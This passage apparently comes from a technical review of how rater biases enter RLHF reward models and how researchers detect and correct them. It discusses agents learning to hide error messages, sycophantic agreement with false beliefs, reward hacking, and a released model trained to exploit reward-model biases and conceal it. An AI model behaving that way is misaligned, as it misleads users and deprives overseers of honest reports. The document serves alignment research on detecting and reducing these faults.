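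They then suppose that the developer knows what raters believe when they see each log. Even then, the developer often cannot work back from the ratings to the values that produced them. Suppose that a log shows a successful installation, and raters think it equally likely that the agent left error messages visible or suppressed them. If they value an installation with visible errors at 6 and one with suppressed errors at 2, they value the log at the average, 4. They would also value it at 4 if the numbers were 2 and 6, or −10 and 18. Their choices determine only the average, so an agent trained on a reward that fits those choices perfectly may still learn to suppress errors.

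The general theorem has the same form. G is the true value of each possible course of events and B is the table of raters' beliefs, so BG is the value they expect on seeing each log. Ratings depend only on BG, so they cannot rule out any change to G that averages to zero under the raters' beliefs for every log, as long as some reward function could produce it. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. In the example with long reports, the ambiguity contains only the zero change and the ratings determine G, because the rewards of separate steps must add up in a way that rules out every alternative.

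A small experiment with simulated raters matched the theory. Standard RLHF did not learn the best behaviour in any of the four settings, while a version that took the raters' beliefs into account learned it in three. Remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The raters' beliefs were known exactly in all four settings, which is unrealistic, but when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, choosing among the rewards that fit is riskier, because some of them lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

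Raters often face the same difficulty when they check a language model's answer. A rater who reads a confident explanation without access to its sources can't check it against them, just as someone who sees only the log can't inspect the installation.

### Learning the bias together with the reward

The impossibility results assume almost nothing about how people err, and some researchers have asked how few assumptions need to be added. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person has the same biases across similar tasks, so a neural network can learn one planner for all the tasks and a separate reward for each. This is not enough, because a planner that works against its rewards, paired with reversed rewards, would still fit the person's behavior on every task. They therefore also assume either that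 the person is close to rational or that the true reward is known for some of the tasks.

They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids. Some of the people were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some were too easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a version with random noise in its choices. The score is the share of the maximum true reward earned by acting on the inferred reward.

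| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a near-rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the ambiguity. When the person was perfectly rational, the method without either assumption predicted 72.4% of actions on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the same method started from a near-rational planner. But the reward inferred without either assumption was almost useless, so a developer who chose between the two by how well they predicted people's actions would have picked the wrong one.

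The neural network used to learn the biases planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner that assumed rationality scored 98.1%, and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% when the person's choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues recommend combining what is known about human biases with what a system can learn from data. The network trained on known rewards also had information that would be missing without clean feedback, since it was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations.

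*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of the rater has to be. It proves that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

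Hong and colleagues prove that, under a further condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person's behaviour. The condition roughly requires that a person's choices respond smoothly and consistently to what they value. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable must not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and most people misjudge gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to how the players behaved.

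Hong and colleagues answer a different question from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They assume that a correct model of the person would identify a single reward, and they set the players' true goal themselves. Their results suggest that a developer who already has a nearly correct model of the raters' bias need not worry much about the remaining error, but they don't show how to get such a model from the ratings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat ambiguity and inaccurate models of people as separate problems, and expect both to persist to some degree outside very narrow tasks.

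### Assumptions that make the truth recoverable

Shah and colleagues' assumption that raters are nearly rational would not help in the example with the false belief. It rules out raters who want the opposite of what they choose, but it allows both raters who add 1.5 points for agreement and raters who value agreement for its own sake, because both are close to rational in most comparisons.

It does help to know what the developer intends. If agreement has no value in itself, the 1.5 points that raters give it are all bias, and subtracting them restores the correct answer's 1-point lead. The estimate of the bias can be rough. A developer who puts it at 1.4 points infers a lead of 0.9, and any estimate above 0.5 ranks the answers correctly. An estimate below 0.5 still trains the model to agree with false beliefs, but more slowly. Overestimating can also do harm, because the same subtraction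 applies when the user is right. In that case the correct answer leads by 2.5 points, and subtracting more than that would train the model to contradict users who are right.

Instead of a statement of intent, we can assume a better source of ratings. Raters who never learn the user's opinion cannot favour it, so when they compare the same two answers they would choose the correct one more often, provided they can recognize it. A rater who can see the full record of what a model did doesn't have to guess at the hidden part. Both assumptions require that R* doesn't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a system can change what its users want, it may be unclear which of their preferences it should serve.

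A developer can also measure the bias on questions with known answers and apply the result to the rest. With 100 comparisons where the user is right and 100 where the user is wrong, the estimate of 1.5 points would have a standard error of about 0.2, easily small enough to rank the two answers. The estimate carries over only if raters favour agreement by the same amount on questions that nobody can check. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were less reliable on harder misconceptions, so an estimate from easy questions may well be too low.

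## Finding the bias in the ratings

Developers have to notice a bias before they can subtract it from the ratings, so a bias that nobody lists stays in the reward. Sharma and colleagues could measure how much hh-rlhf rewards agreement because agreement was on their list of 23 features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found the familiar biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with new ones towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position.

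Identification means finding biases in the ratings without knowing in advance what they are. The developer starts with a set of comparisons, or a reward model trained on them, and produces a list of rewarded features. Someone then has to decide which are errors. Researchers compile the list by comparing chosen responses with rejected ones, by editing responses and seeing how the score changes, by tracing a fault to the ratings that caused it, or by working backwards from a model already trained on the ratings.

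### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a numerical representation of a text as a combination of a few features from a larger set. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as "uses emojis", although nobody specified them beforehand.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, train one on the difference between the two responses in each comparison. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model then labels other pairs from the description alone, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't predict where it appears. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's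 chance of winning, with length held constant. Some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
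| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Across seven datasets, the listed features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They therefore capture most of what a reward model can learn from the ratings, but miss about a third of it.

This method can't identify two kinds of bias. The first involves features on which the two responses in a pair never differ. If both always flatter the user, for instance, the comparisons contain no evidence about flattery. The second depends on whether a response is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the text representations they used probably don't encode correctness. The method could list a feature such as "agrees with the user", but it couldn't separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

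Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a similar method and then train a model to see whether its predictions come true. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They apply a sparse autoencoder to a language model's internal activations on each prompt and both responses. Because it often splits one behaviour into many narrow features, they cluster the features that tend to appear together.
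2. For each comparison, they score every cluster by how much more strongly its features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
3. They group similar comparisons and subtract the average score outside a group from the average inside it. This removes differences that run through the whole dataset. Chosen responses may be longer, for example, and so contain more of most features.
4. They test each difference with Welch's test, which compares the averages of two groups that may vary by different amounts.

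They look for bias in two ways. In the prompt-specific view, they group comparisons by what the prompt is about, which can show that the ratings reward refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless ones. In the global view, they start from a response feature and search the whole dataset for places where the ratings favour or penalize it, keeping only the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

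Suppose, in an invented example, that the chosen response contains more praise than the rejected one in 40% of 300 comparisons about physics, and less in 20%. In the rest of a large dataset, the figures are 25% and 20%. The average scores are then 0.20 and 0.05, and the difference of 0.15 is about 3.5 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in roughly one test in 2,000, so a search over 10,000 combinations of groups and features would turn up about five. Nearly all of these would pass the split-half check, because an effect that strong in the full data almost always has the same sign in both halves.

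As a more demanding check, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its responses before and after. The global view's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9), while the prompt-specific view's accounted for 58%. The prompt-specific view's groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

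These figures are evidence that a model learns what the comparisons appear to reward. They don't test the plain-language descriptions, since the predictions and the outcomes use the same features, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself. Bhalla and colleagues tested some of the behaviours separately. The global view had shown many comparisons that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after training the model did worse on public benchmarks for safety. The prompt-specific view had shown sycophancy on physics questions, and the trained model adopted users' speculative framing more readily.

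On general sycophancy benchmarks, however, the model already scored high before preference training, and the training changed its score only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues found little sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics group, so most of the model's general sycophancy must have come from an earlier stage. Reward models can also have biases that don't come from the ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models and traced differences in the values they favour to the language models they were built from. An audit of the ratings would miss such a bias, so it also makes sense to examine the reward model directly.

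### Editing one feature at a time

A feature can predict which response raters prefer without being the reason they prefer it. If well-organized answers also tend to be correct, raters who care only about correctness will seem to reward organization. A more direct test is to edit a response so that the feature changes and as little else as possible does.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two responses, the explainer suggests behaviours that might account for the gap in their scores. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer then trains on the explanations that passed.

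In one example the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the suggested behaviour is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger one lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Part of the first gain may be a reward for stating the right answer clearly rather than for putting it first, because the weaker response had confusingly credited cattle with wings.

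Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so about 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The method therefore finds real influences on the score, but more than half of its suggestions fail. A behaviour that passes on many pairs is much better evidence of a bias than one that passes once.

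He and colleagues derived six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, widening the scope of the answer, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also have a language model propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Few people would have thought to check for redundant spacing. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI turn a reward model into a readable rubric, so that a person can inspect the criteria behind its scores.

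### Tracing a fault to particular ratings

Knowing that a reward model favours flattery doesn't tell a developer which ratings taught it to. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for them with a small set of trusted comparisons. An influence function estimates how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if one training rating counted slightly more. For a rating d, the estimate is

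I(d) = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the training loss on that rating, which gives the direction the rating pushes the model's parameters. ∇L_trusted is the same quantity for the trusted set, and the matrix H⁻¹ accounts for the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means the rating makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons, so the ratings with the highest values are the most suspect. For a language model, H is far too large to invert exactly, so Min and colleagues use an approximation and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

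To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf and flipped about 4% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. The trusted set contained 171 comparisons in which the better response was helpful and objective. A flipped label had a higher influence value than an unflipped one 71% of the time (an AUC of 0.711, where guessing gives 0.5). The figure was 80% for a bias towards long answers, with a much larger trusted set.

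An AUC of 0.711 is too low to find rare errors without many false alarms. If the influence values of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the roughly 625 flipped ratings would also flag about 3,100 others, so only one in eleven flagged ratings would be flipped. The highest values are more informative. When Min and colleagues applied the length test to the original ratings, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious ratings mislabelled, compared with 13 of a random 100. The test is therefore useful for choosing which ratings to check again, but not for correcting them automatically, since the reviewers judged 38 of the 100 most suspicious ratings correct.

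The trusted set is a small amount of clean feedback. About 50 comparisons can be enough, but they have to resemble the training data. When the trusted set came from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. A trusted set of easy comparisons may therefore be of little use for finding bias in ratings of hard ones.

### Working backwards from a trained model

Sometimes a developer has neither the ratings nor the reward model, only a model that has already trained on them. The formula for the trained policy can then be run in reverse:

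r(x, y) = [ln π(y | x) − ln π_base(y | x)] / β + a constant for each prompt.

In the earlier example, training at β = 1 raised agreement from 30% to 54% and lowered correction from 70% to 46%. The logarithms of the new-to-old ratios are 0.59 for agreement and −0.42 for correction. They differ by 1, the reward gap that produced the change.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this reward from sampled responses alone. It trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five responses to the same prompt, the other four of which come from the base model. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to the kinds of response that training made more common. A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into contributions from separate features.

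In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores correlated with the real ones at 0.81 to 0.91. Since several rewards can explain the same trained model, Beigi and colleagues aim only for one that accounts for the change in behaviour.

To find the features responsible for a fault, Beigi and colleagues collect examples of reward hacking, in which a response scores high without being good. They flag features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual to the score on these examples. For a bias towards length, they found 22 such features, including restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. This step needs about 100 to 500 examples, which they list as a limitation because collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like.

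The reconstructed reward can only account for behaviour that changed. If a model agreed with false beliefs in 90% of its answers both before and after training, the formula gives agreement no reward. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison starting from that stage would miss most of it. A model may also conceal what it has learned. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it does so. Other researchers can use it to test auditing methods.

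### Who decides that a feature is an error

A list of rewarded features doesn't show which of them deserve the reward. In LMArena, refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons in which this feature was strongest and classed the preference as an error, because the refusals were correct and the other response was often unsafe. The preference would have been sensible if the models had been refusing harmless requests. In Community Alignment, the ratings penalize sustainability. The examples suggested that it wasn't relevant to those prompts, and hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

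Each method needs a standard for what counts as an error. Bhalla and colleagues leave that decision to a person who browses the results. In the influence method, the standard comes from the trusted set, and in IR³ it comes from the examples of hacking. A curator who mistook warm agreement for helpfulness would fill the trusted set with it, and the influence method would then flag ratings that favoured honest corrections as errors.

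He and colleagues use human preferences as the standard. They keep a behaviour as a candidate bias only if the reward model's preference differed from the human label on that pair and the behaviour passed both edits. GPT-5.5 then filters the candidates. This works for biases that the reward model acquired by itself, but if raters prefer a flattering answer and the reward model has learned to prefer it too, there is no disagreement to make the behaviour a candidate. In a separate analysis of the same reward model, He and colleagues found that it favours friendly, validating phrasing, which they connect with sycophancy. This preference isn't among the six candidate biases, perhaps because the raters shared it.

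Auditors also miss biases they have no concept for. A sparse autoencoder may find a feature that nobody can describe, and Movva and colleagues' procedure drops any feature without a reliable description. Even when a feature is clearly described, auditors can disagree about whether it is a bias. Precise statements of uncertainty are one of the six candidate biases, but a well-founded error range improves an answer. In He and colleagues' example, the edited response claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" without any basis in the prompt. The problem is that the number is unsupported, and a general penalty on stated uncertainty would also discourage honest estimates of it.

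Identifying a bias still takes human judgement, but people only have to form an opinion about a short description and some examples, rather than find the right answer to each of thousands of hard cases. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers to review 47 features that predicted preferences across five datasets. The researchers could interpret all 47 and rated 41 as helpful.

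One such judgement can correct many labels. After deciding that LMArena's raters were wrong to penalize refusals of harmful requests, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons where that feature was strongest, without having anyone rate them again. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe response in 8.9% of test cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. After the reversal it did so in 46.2%, and its performance on other tasks didn't measurably change. It still chose an unsafe response in more than half the cases, so that one feature didn't capture the whole problem.

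This approach suits refusals better than sycophancy. A person can usually see that a request is harmful without specialist knowledge, but finding the comparisons in which an agreeable answer was rated above a truthful one requires knowing whether the user was right.

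## Correcting the reward once the bias is known

Once developers have decided that a feature is being rewarded by mistake, they can try to stop rewarding it by subtracting a penalty from the score, editing the reward model, changing how much each rating counts in its training, or building the reward from written criteria instead. Each approach requires some knowledge of the bias, but not a correct rating for every answer.

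### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing

Shapira and colleagues ask how large a penalty on agreement has to be. They look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that exact training would produce it if the reward on prompts with a false belief were

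r(x, y) − λ A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't.

The size of λ follows from the formula for the trained policy. As before, p is the share of base answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. Training gives agreement a total weight of p·m₁ and correction a total weight of (1 − p)·m₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−βλ). Agreement keeps its original share when both groups grow by the same factor, so that m₁ exp(−βλ) = m₀. Solving for λ gives

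λ* = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)).

The maximum with 0 covers prompts where training would already reduce agreement, which need no penalty.

In the earlier example, 30% of base answers agree with the false belief, and agreement earns one point more than correction. This makes m₁ = exp(β) and m₀ = 1, so λ* = 1. The penalty cancels the extra point, so agreement stays at 30% for any β. Because the penalty takes the same amount off every agreeing answer, it doesn't change how the reward ranks corrections, and a clear correction still scores higher than a curt one.

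Subtracting the average reward gap is not always enough. Suppose half of the agreeing answers score 2 and the other half score 0, while every correction scores 0. The average gap is still one point, but at β = 3 the answers that score 2 account for nearly all of m₁, and λ* is 1.77. A developer who subtracted only one point would get agreement in 81% of answers.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts. For example, suppose agreement earns two extra points on half the prompts and none on the rest, with a base rate of 30% on both. At β = 1, a penalty of about 1.2 holds the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

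The smallest penalty only restores the base rate, so it would leave the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning. A larger penalty can lower the rate further. In the 30% example, a penalty of 3.1 at β = 1 would reduce agreement to 5%, but the policy would be further from the one that ordinary RLHF produces.

The penalty also requires a detector of agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain false beliefs. A developer who can't identify those prompts would have to penalize all agreement, including agreement with users who are right. Detecting agreement is also difficult, since users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can look like a soft endorsement. During training, the model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief in words that the detector classifies as neutral.

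### Early evidence from a probe

The derivation is theoretical, but Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that penalties of this kind can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations, using answers labelled sycophantic or not. The probe gives each answer a score S, and the new reward is R − λS. They chose λ so that, across 32 answers to the same request, the penalty varied on average three-quarters as much as the original reward.

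They then asked a language model, OpenChat-3.5, for feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem in one version of the request, said they disliked it in another, and gave no opinion in a third. GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Best-of-N selection with the original reward, UltraRM, increased this gap as N rose towards 32, while selection with the penalized reward reduced it.

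This test selects among existing answers, which puts less pressure on the probe than training would. Feedback on poems is also an easy case for a penalty. The user's taste should not affect a critic's judgement of the poem, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the user is right. A penalty is harder to apply to factual questions, where an answer that agrees with the user may be correct.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

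Instead of subtracting a penalty, a developer can remove the biased feature from the representation that the reward model uses to score answers. Fein and colleagues call their version mechanistic reward shaping. They collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They record the reward model's final-layer activations on both texts and average the difference over many pairs. Scaled to length 1, this average is a direction p in the space of activations. For any new answer with activations h, they compute

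h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then scores h′ instead of h. No retraining is needed, and the developer has to supply only examples of the feature.

This worked for three of the biases they studied in five reward models:

- **Length.** The oldest model rewarded long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite fault, and preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected. The edit reduced both faults. In the oldest model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.
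- **Uncertainty.** When a correct answer included an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. The edit reduced this penalty and made the models more willing to prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one.
- **Position.** The edit significantly reduced this bias in three of the five models.

The edits had little effect on general quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections combined. When the length-corrected models selected the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

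Two biases resisted the linear fix: the one towards particular language models' styles, and sycophancy. Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy only on questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion:

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
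| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Removing a direction for agreement could not lower the values in the first column without also lowering those in the second or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the models' activations. The result also makes sense because removing one direction treats all agreement alike, while the right correction depends on whether the user is right. Treating all agreement alike did no harm on the poems, where the user's opinion should never matter.

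### Choosing edits for a new dataset

A correction that helps on one dataset may be irrelevant on another. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare a set of edits in advance and choose among them when a new dataset arrives. They change only the reward head, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Their method has three steps:

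1. They train a sparse autoencoder on a public preference dataset, with one dimension reserved for each of several named features, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Rewrites that deliberately add or remove a feature help tie each dimension to its meaning.
2. For each feature, they find the direction in the representation that varies with it, and reduce the reward head's weight along that direction. They choose the strength that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.
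3. On the new dataset, they rank the features by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit changes the scores. They combine the two rankings and apply up to four edits.

The third step needs no preference labels, only answers and their scores. With 200 examples from each part of a dataset, it chose the same edits as with the full data in 97% of trials. Average accuracy over five reward models was as follows:

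| Test | Original | Retrained to reduce bias | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

On the first two tests, style tends to favour the worse answer. The original models scored below chance on Arena-StyleConflict, and the edits raised them only to about chance, which left much of the problem unsolved.

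Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models against one of the reward models. With the original reward, Llama-3.2-3B's sycophancy score, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.06 to 0.11. With the edited reward, it fell to 0.03, and answer quality was nearly the same. This is more encouraging than Fein and colleagues' result, but sycophancy was already rare in these models, and a lower score doesn't show whether they still agreed with users who were right.

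The method still depends on the list of features and the preference pairs that people supplied for the first two steps. The selection rule also treats dependence on a listed feature as a fault. On a dataset where longer answers really are better, the reward would rightly vary strongly with length, but the rule could still lead to correcting that dependence.

### Changing the weight of each rating

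A reward model learns its biases partly from its training data, so a developer can also keep all the ratings but give some more weight than others. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculate a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs. They use RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted on Easy questions, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted on Hard questions, and the styles match on Normal questions. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy questions and badly on Hard ones.

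They first train a reward model on the unweighted data. They then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that still fit the data well. If the loss on a training pair rises and falls together with the loss on Hard questions across these versions, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues ask for a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower one on Normal and Hard questions, and solve for the smallest set of changes s that would have this effect. The weight of pair j becomes

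ρⱼ = 1 + α sⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the correction. About 5% of the weights come out negative, which means that the pair pushes the model the wrong way. For these pairs, they swap the chosen and rejected responses. They then train a new reward model on the weighted data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
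| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new model relies less on style, but it isn't more accurate overall. The loss on Easy questions is partly intended, since style had been helping there. But the drop in Easy accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%, was unintended. There, the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a correction against length favours the refusal. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace most of the damage to a small group of pairs whose rejected response was a short refusal. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject area, raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

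The weights also reduced bias in smaller and larger models of the same family without being recalculated. But the method does use clean feedback, because RM-Bench's correct labels determine the weights. The gain on Hard questions was measured with the same labels, so it may overstate how well the correction would work elsewhere.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge which ratings to trust. Their targets are errors that psychologists have documented in human reasoning. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response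 reflects such a bias. The weight of the comparison is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The weight multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a comparison with a weight near 0 has little effect on the reward model.

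This weighting can reverse a majority. If three ratings favour the biased answer and one favours the sound one, the three may have a combined weight of about 0.15, against 0.95 for the fourth. The judge looks at the chosen response as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in the Linda problem still counts fully.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before any training, 1.7% after training in the usual way, and 67.6% after training with the weights. With five biased labels for every correct one, accuracy after training with the weights was 53.5%.

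The gains depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. On the 21 biases that it recognized at least 85% of the time, accuracy improved by more than 80 points over ordinary training. On the four where it was close to guessing, accuracy improved by at most one point. The method therefore needs a judge that can recognize the bias, in place of raters who are free of it. To recognize sycophancy, a judge would often need to know whether the user's belief is true. The method also uses some clean feedback: 20 labelled examples per bias to correct a judge that is consistently backwards, and a validation set with known answers to choose k and θ.

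### Building the reward from a written rubric

These corrections all begin with a reward model whose criteria are hidden. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make the criteria explicit. They start from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a document that describes how the models should behave. With the help of a language model, they turn it into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, and use 89 of them in their experiments. Another language model grades each response on every item. The reward is a weighted sum of the grades,

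r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where sᵢ is the grade on item i and wᵢ is its weight. They fit the weights to rankings of responses made by the model they are about to train, which follows the constitution when it ranks.

To grade sycophancy, the judge compares a response with the model's responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Agreement counts as sycophantic only if the opinion changed the substance of the response, so grading doesn't require knowing whether the user is right.

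For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning the rankings had rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. This would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here a developer can read the weight and change it. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, used the new reward to select responses, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked the model to rate the same text for a user who liked it and one who disliked it. As the penalty increased, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained, partly because of grading errors.

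Developers can also rule out such weights before fitting by adding a sign constraint, which requires every desirable behaviour to have a weight of at least zero and every undesirable one a weight of at most zero. The ratings can then determine how much each behaviour matters, but not whether it is good or bad. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results with this version. But a sign constraint is a weaker correction than a penalty. If biased ratings would give sycophancy a positive weight, the constraint will usually set that weight to zero, which doesn't discourage the sycophancy the model already shows.

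A second experiment suggests that the rubric can block a bias even without the constraint. The researchers altered the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in a task where a model recommends one of two jobs. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with rubric rewards picked up little, whether or not the signs were fixed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the fitted reward had no direct way to favour the stereotype.

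Leaving an undesirable behaviour out of the rubric also means the developer can't control it directly, and training may increase it because it helps with another item. Gaebler and colleagues selected responses from fixed sets and did not train against the rubric with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well the rubric would work under strong optimization.

### Whether fixing the known biases is enough

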